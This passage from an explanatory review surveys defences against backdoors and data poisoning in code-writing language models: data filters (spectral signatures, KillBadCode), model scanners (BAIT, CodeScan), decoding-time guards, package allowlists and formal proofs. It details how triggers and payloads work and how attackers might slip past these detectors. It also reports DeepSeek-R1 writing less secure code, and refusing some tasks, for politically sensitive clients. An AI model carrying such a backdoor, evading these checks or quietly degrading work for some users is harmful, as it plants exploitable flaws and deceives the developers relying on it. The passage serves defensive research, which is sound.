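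In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2026) suspected that researchers had been using the spectral signature method with the wrong settings. They poisoned models that write short descriptions of functions, using three kinds of trigger and poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. Without a defence, every attack succeeded 100% of the time. They then tested 28 combinations of settings for each attack, varying the number of directions used for the score, the model that supplied the representations, and the share of data removed.

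In two-thirds of the attack scenarios, the best settings were not the usual ones, and they lowered the attack success rate by an average of 41.67 percentage points more. With randomly generated dead code as the trigger and a poisoning rate of 5%, the attack succeeded every time under the usual settings but only 4.29% of the time under better ones.

Finding those settings is harder for a real defender. The researchers filtered the data, retrained the model and tested it with the attacker's trigger, which a defender wouldn't know. The full set of experiments took 1,260 hours on a powerful graphics processor. They also propose a measure that predicts the result without retraining for every setting, but no single configuration was best against all attacks. Every configuration removed 10% or 15% of the data, so a developer facing a poisoning rate of 1% would lose at least nine clean examples for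 each poisoned one removed.

Le and colleagues also found that the share of poison removed is a poor predictor of whether the attack still works. This makes sense if the number of poisoned files matters most, as Souly and colleagues found, because a filter that removes 90% of the poison can still leave enough poisoned files for the attack to work.

### Code that looks unnatural

Another way to filter the data is to look for words that don't fit the surrounding code. *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called KillBadCode. Users don't have to know the trigger or train a large model, but they need about 2,000 clean code samples.

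KillBadCode uses the clean samples to build a simple statistical model that predicts each token from the three before it. It then deletes one token at a time from each snippet in the suspect data and measures how much easier the rest of the snippet becomes to predict. Deleting a harmless token can also make a single snippet easier to predict, so the method adds up the improvements for each token over the whole dataset. It treats the ten tokens with the highest totals as triggers and removes every example that contains one of them.

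The researchers tested five kinds of trigger on four tasks, with 1% of the examples poisoned. The method found every poisoned example in all 20 tests. The paper reports that it also removed an average of 8.30% of the clean examples, although the detailed results average just under 7%. At 8.30%, a developer with 10,000 examples would lose about 820 clean ones while removing 100 poisoned ones. That loss may be acceptable when code is plentiful.

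KillBadCode took between 5 and 43 minutes. Spectral signatures took from 36 minutes to almost 25 hours on the same data, with most of that time spent training the model, and found less than half of the poison in every test. More powerful language models made KillBadCode worse. With CodeLlama in place of the simple model, it took over 21 hours and flagged 92.87% of the clean examples. A large model can use the whole snippet to interpret an odd word, so the word stands out less.

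After cleaning, a model trained to repair code still produced the attacker's program for 15.18% of triggered inputs in one test, although models trained on clean data never did. This is hard to reconcile with the perfect detection rate. Either some of the poison remained or something else went wrong.

An attacker who knows about KillBadCode can choose triggers that fit in better. Sun and colleagues tried two such attacks, and the method still found about 95% of the poisoned examples on average. Very common words would be harder to detect, but they make weak triggers. The word "get", for instance, appears in 61% of the Python examples in one of the datasets, so it comes before all kinds of clean code and a model doesn't learn to connect it with the payload.

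KillBadCode has little to detect in clean-prompt poisoning, which adds no trigger. A poisoned Flask file contains only words that Flask programmers write anyway. The method also doesn't cover triggers in comments, and the researchers did not test it on attacks that make a model write insecure code in an otherwise normal program.

### Probing the finished model

Someone who downloads or rents a model can't filter its training data but can test its suggestions. The main difficulty is not knowing the trigger. BAIT, a scanner for general language models, doesn't need it, because once a poisoned model has written the first token of its payload, it tends to write the rest even without the trigger. BAIT therefore adds each token in the vocabulary to a set of harmless prompts and looks for one that always leads to the same continuation.

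The BAIT scanner works well for ordinary text. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports that it achieved an average ROC-AUC of 0.98 on 153 models, compared with 0.61 for other methods. A score of 1 means perfect separation of poisoned from clean models, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. BAIT also doesn't need access to a model's weights. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes tests on three closed OpenAI models that researchers had poisoned through the company's fine-tuning service.

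Code is difficult for BAIT for two reasons. A poisoned Flask model writes a different file name and different variable names each time, so its outputs differ even when they all contain the payload. Clean models can also be very repetitive, and may, for example, write the same list of month names after the word "month" whatever the prompt. When Yan and colleagues gave BAIT the correct first token for 84 poisoned code models, it recovered the payload from only 36 of them (42.9%). Their own scanner, CodeScan, recovered it from 82.

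CodeScan compares the structure of programs instead of their exact words:

1. The defender names a weakness, such as cross-site scripting, and supplies 20 clean prompts where it could occur. Each prompt is the beginning of a real program, cut off just before the security-relevant call.
2. The scanner adds one token from the vocabulary to all 20 prompts and has the model continue each of them.
3. It replaces names, values and arguments in the outputs with placeholders, then groups the outputs line by line according to their structure.
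4. If a structure keeps recurring, the scanner reconstructs a typical version of the code by taking the most common choice for each part.
5. A language model, GPT-5 mini, checks this code for the named weakness. If it finds the weakness, CodeScan reports the model as poisoned. Otherwise, it moves on to the next token.

In step 3, the scanner continues with the largest group if it has more than five outputs and is at least twice as big as the next. If the 20 outputs fall into groups of 14, 3, 2 and 1, the scanner continues with the group of 14. If no group meets both conditions, the scanner calculates the entropy of the group sizes, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of outputs in group i. It drops the token if H exceeds 85% of the maximum, log₂ K for K groups. Groups of 5, 4, 4, 3, 2 and 2 have an entropy of 2.50 out of a possible 2.58, or 97%, so the scanner would drop that token.

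The researchers tested 117 models based on CodeLlama, Qwen2.5-Coder and StarCoder2. Most had 7 billion weights, and the largest had 34 billion. The attacks were Covert, TrojanPuzzle, CodeBreaker and the plain attack, each with and without an added trigger. The weaknesses were cross-site scripting, skipped certificate checks, and opening a program to connections from any network. The table gives averages over the three weaknesses for the smaller models. The F1 score is 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision, which falls with false detections, and R is recall, which falls with missed ones.

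| Method | F1 score on poisoned models | False alarms on clean models | Average time per poisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAIT | 0.17 | 70.4% | 4.5 hours |
| BAIT, with GPT-5 mini checking its findings | 0.31 | 0% | 5.3 hours |
| GPT-5 mini alone, without grouping | 0.96 | 11.1% | 2.9 hours |
| CodeScan | 0.98 | 7.4% | 1.0 hour |

CodeScan flagged all 84 of the smaller poisoned models and recovered the wrong code from only three. GPT-5 mini did almost as well without the grouping step, which mainly saves time and money. In one comparison on skipped certificate checks, using GPT-5 mini cost about 2 cents with grouping and $2.68 without it.

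The F1 score of 0.98 leaves out the false alarms on clean models, which matter most when poison is rare. If one in 1,000 published models had a particular planted weakness, scanning 1,000 models would flag the poisoned one and about 74 clean ones. A defender who scans for many weaknesses gets false alarms from each scan. The average time also covers only poisoned models, where the scanner stops as soon as it finds the payload. The scanner called a model clean if it found nothing in six hours.

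Lowering the poisoning rate doesn't help an attacker evade detection. In tests with CodeLlama, CodeScan could recover the payload even when the model rarely suggested it on its own. An attacker gains a little by planting several versions of the same weakness. When the researchers planted three versions in one model, CodeScan missed one. But that version appeared as the first suggestion for only 1 of 20 prompts, and finding either of the others would have been enough to reject the model.

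CodeScan's main limit is that the defender has to name the weakness in advance. The researchers argue that security teams already work from lists of common weaknesses and that attackers tend to choose from the same lists. This approach doesn't cover ordinary-looking package names or malicious code like that planted by Hossen and colleagues, which had a different payload in every answer. The tests also left out the formatting trigger used by Tran and colleagues, who paired every vulnerable training example with a secure one. Such training might teach a model to avoid the payload when the trigger is absent, even after the payload's first token.

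If a scan finds a problem, the developer can try to repair the model by pruning and fine-tuning it, as Rubel and colleagues did. Schuster and colleagues removed 80% of the units in GPT-2's last layer, and the share of files for which it ranked ECB first fell from 100% to 0%. The repair reduced general accuracy by up to 2.3 percentage points for GPT-2 and 6.9 for Pythia, more than the attacks had. In one test, Pythia still ranked SSLv3 first for 37.7% of files.

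### Blocking the payload as the model writes

A defender who controls how the model picks each token can intervene while the model writes. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces such a defence for models that write Verilog, a language for designing chips. A security hole in a finished chip is very expensive or impossible to fix, so it helps to stop the payload before anyone uses the code.

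The method assumes that attackers put triggers in wording that doesn't affect what the circuit should do. For example, a user might request a "security" 8-bit counter with clean code. A small model with 0.6 billion weights shortens this to a request for an 8-bit counter. The main model then predicts each token twice, once from the full request and once from the shortened one. If the predictions are similar, generation continues as usual. If they differ sharply, the extra wording must be changing the output, so the method gives more weight to the prediction from the shortened request.

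The researchers tested three models with 7 billion weights and three triggers: a rare word, a sentence asking for correct code, and the word "security". The average attack success rate fell from 89% to 2.16% on one set of tasks and 1.39% on another. The code passed its tests at least as often as before. The method requires the small model and a second prediction for every token.

The assumption about wording holds when the trigger is a fixed phrase, but not in clean-prompt poisoning. If the payload appears whenever someone asks for a script that manages files, the task itself is the trigger, so shortening the request doesn't remove it. The method might also do harm outside chip design, because it treats requests for security as optional wording, and such requests helped the agents in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*.

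Package names are easier to control because a registry has a complete list of the valid ones. PackMonitor, by Liu and colleagues, detects install commands in the model's output. When the model starts to write a package name, PackMonitor sets to zero the probability of any token that can't lead to a name on the list. PyPI alone has more than 700,000 packages, so to save time PackMonitor converts the list in advance into a kind of map of which characters can follow which.

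This reduced invented names in install commands to zero for all five models tested and added only 0.05 to 0.3 seconds per answer. Other approaches left some invented names. Giving DeepSeek-Coder a list of relevant real packages lowered its rate of invented names from 16.14% to 12.24%, and asking CodeLlama to check its own answer lowered its rate from 26.28% to 25.51%. Fine-tuning lowered the rate for some models to as little as 2.66% but could make them worse at programming.

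The full registry can include an attacker's packages, so a company can get more protection by using its own list of approved packages, though it must review each addition. Enforcing the list again at installation also makes sense, because PackMonitor ignores `import` lines, and a programmer who sees an unfamiliar name in one may install the package by hand. Specifying the exact version of each package prevents a later malicious update from being installed automatically.

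### Checking the finished code

Checks on the finished code don't depend on how the payload got there, so they also catch context poisoning and accidental mistakes. Static analysis takes little compute but misses some disguised payloads, such as CodeBreaker's. A second model can catch most of these, preferably one from a different developer, since two models trained on the same poisoned files may miss the same payloads. The main drawback is false alarms, and Yan and colleagues attribute most of CodeScan's few errors to the model that judged the code.

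Other payloads need different checks. A blocklist can stop known scam addresses, and a detector like the one for SilentCall can stop a suspicious command before an agent runs it. None of these checks would detect a weakness that nobody has thought to look for.

### Proving that a flaw is absent

A machine-checked proof can rule out a class of flaws. The programmer states exactly what the software must never do, and someone writes a mathematical argument that the software never does it. A small program called a proof checker then verifies every step. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the code or the proof, so even a poisoned model that wrote both could not get a false proof accepted.

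Until recently, such proofs took too much work for most software. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), verifying the core of the operating system seL4 took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, and a verified C compiler took about three person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

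The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude turned these tests into precise statements and proved them for every input under 64 megabytes. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

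EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs guarantee the tested parts of each library finish without a crash, memory error or failed internal check. The proofs cover 239 entry points and assume a particular model of the processor and of Linux. Within those limits, they would rule out a buffer overflow, whether a careless programmer or a poisoned model wrote it.

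Proofs that a program doesn't crash would not exclude most of the payloads that researchers have planted. A program can run without crashing while it displays a visitor's name unescaped, encrypts in ECB mode, skips certificate checks or uploads passwords. To exclude cross-site scripting, someone would have to state and prove that the program escapes everything a visitor enters before putting it on a page. Claude did prove one stronger kind of statement, that the Linux kernel's version of the compression library zlib follows its published standard.

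If a poisoned model writes the statement to be proved, it could leave out the one case the attacker wants to exploit, and the checker would accept the proof. People would therefore still have to read the statement, although it's usually much shorter than the code.

### Telling poison from bad habits

Most of these defences find insecure code without showing where it came from. CodeScan reports a model as poisoned if it keeps producing the same vulnerable structure, but clean models also repeat insecure code. CodeScan might well flag clean models if someone scanned for the two weaknesses that Santos de Moura and colleagues found in almost every model.

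A weakness that appears only under certain conditions looks more suspicious, because backdoors behave this way. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) found this pattern in DeepSeek-R1. The researchers ran the published weights directly, so no filter in DeepSeek's app could have affected the answers. They gave the model 50 programming tasks, each with 121 versions of a sentence saying whom the code was for. They collected five answers for each combination, and another language model judged how secure the code was.

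The share of vulnerable answers rose from 19% with no added sentence to 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. References to Uyghurs and to Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure, though none of these details were relevant to the programming tasks.

The effect was modest, however. Each version of the sentence produced 250 answers, so 27.2% means 68 vulnerable programs, about 20 more than without the sentence. With 121 versions, a few differences of that size could arise by chance. A person checked 85 of the judging model's verdicts and found 91% of them correct. The model's mistakes could explain the difference only if it applied a stricter standard to code for the politically sensitive clients.

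CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese law requires AI services to follow "core socialist values", and CrowdStrike suggests that training the model to comply may have taught it to associate certain groups with something bad. That association may then have affected the code it wrote. The model also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after planning a full answer in its reasoning, so it had clearly learned to treat the group differently.

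The kinds of mistakes also fit this explanation better than they fit a planted payload. One payment program contained hard-coded passwords, an unsafe way of reading user data, and invalid PHP. A website for a Uyghur community had no working login protection. An attacker would normally want one particular weakness that they know how to exploit reliably, and would have no use for code that doesn't run.

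Finding the same pattern in a second model wouldn't settle the question either, because a model can evidently inherit such behaviour by training on another model's output, and its developer may not know. CrowdStrike saw similar and often stronger effects in a smaller model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers.

The training data could provide better evidence. A developer could search it for files that combine the suspected trigger with the payload, retrain without them, and see whether the behaviour disappears. That would show which files caused it but not why someone wrote them, since honest programmers also call Jinja2 directly. Signs of deliberate preparation would be stronger evidence of intent, such as the identifying lines that Schuster and colleagues inserted exactly 11 times per file, or TrojanPuzzle's copies that differ only in a random word. The accounts that published the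 files might also be new, linked to each other, or promoted with bought stars. DeepSeek released R1's weights but not its training data, so outsiders can't make these checks.
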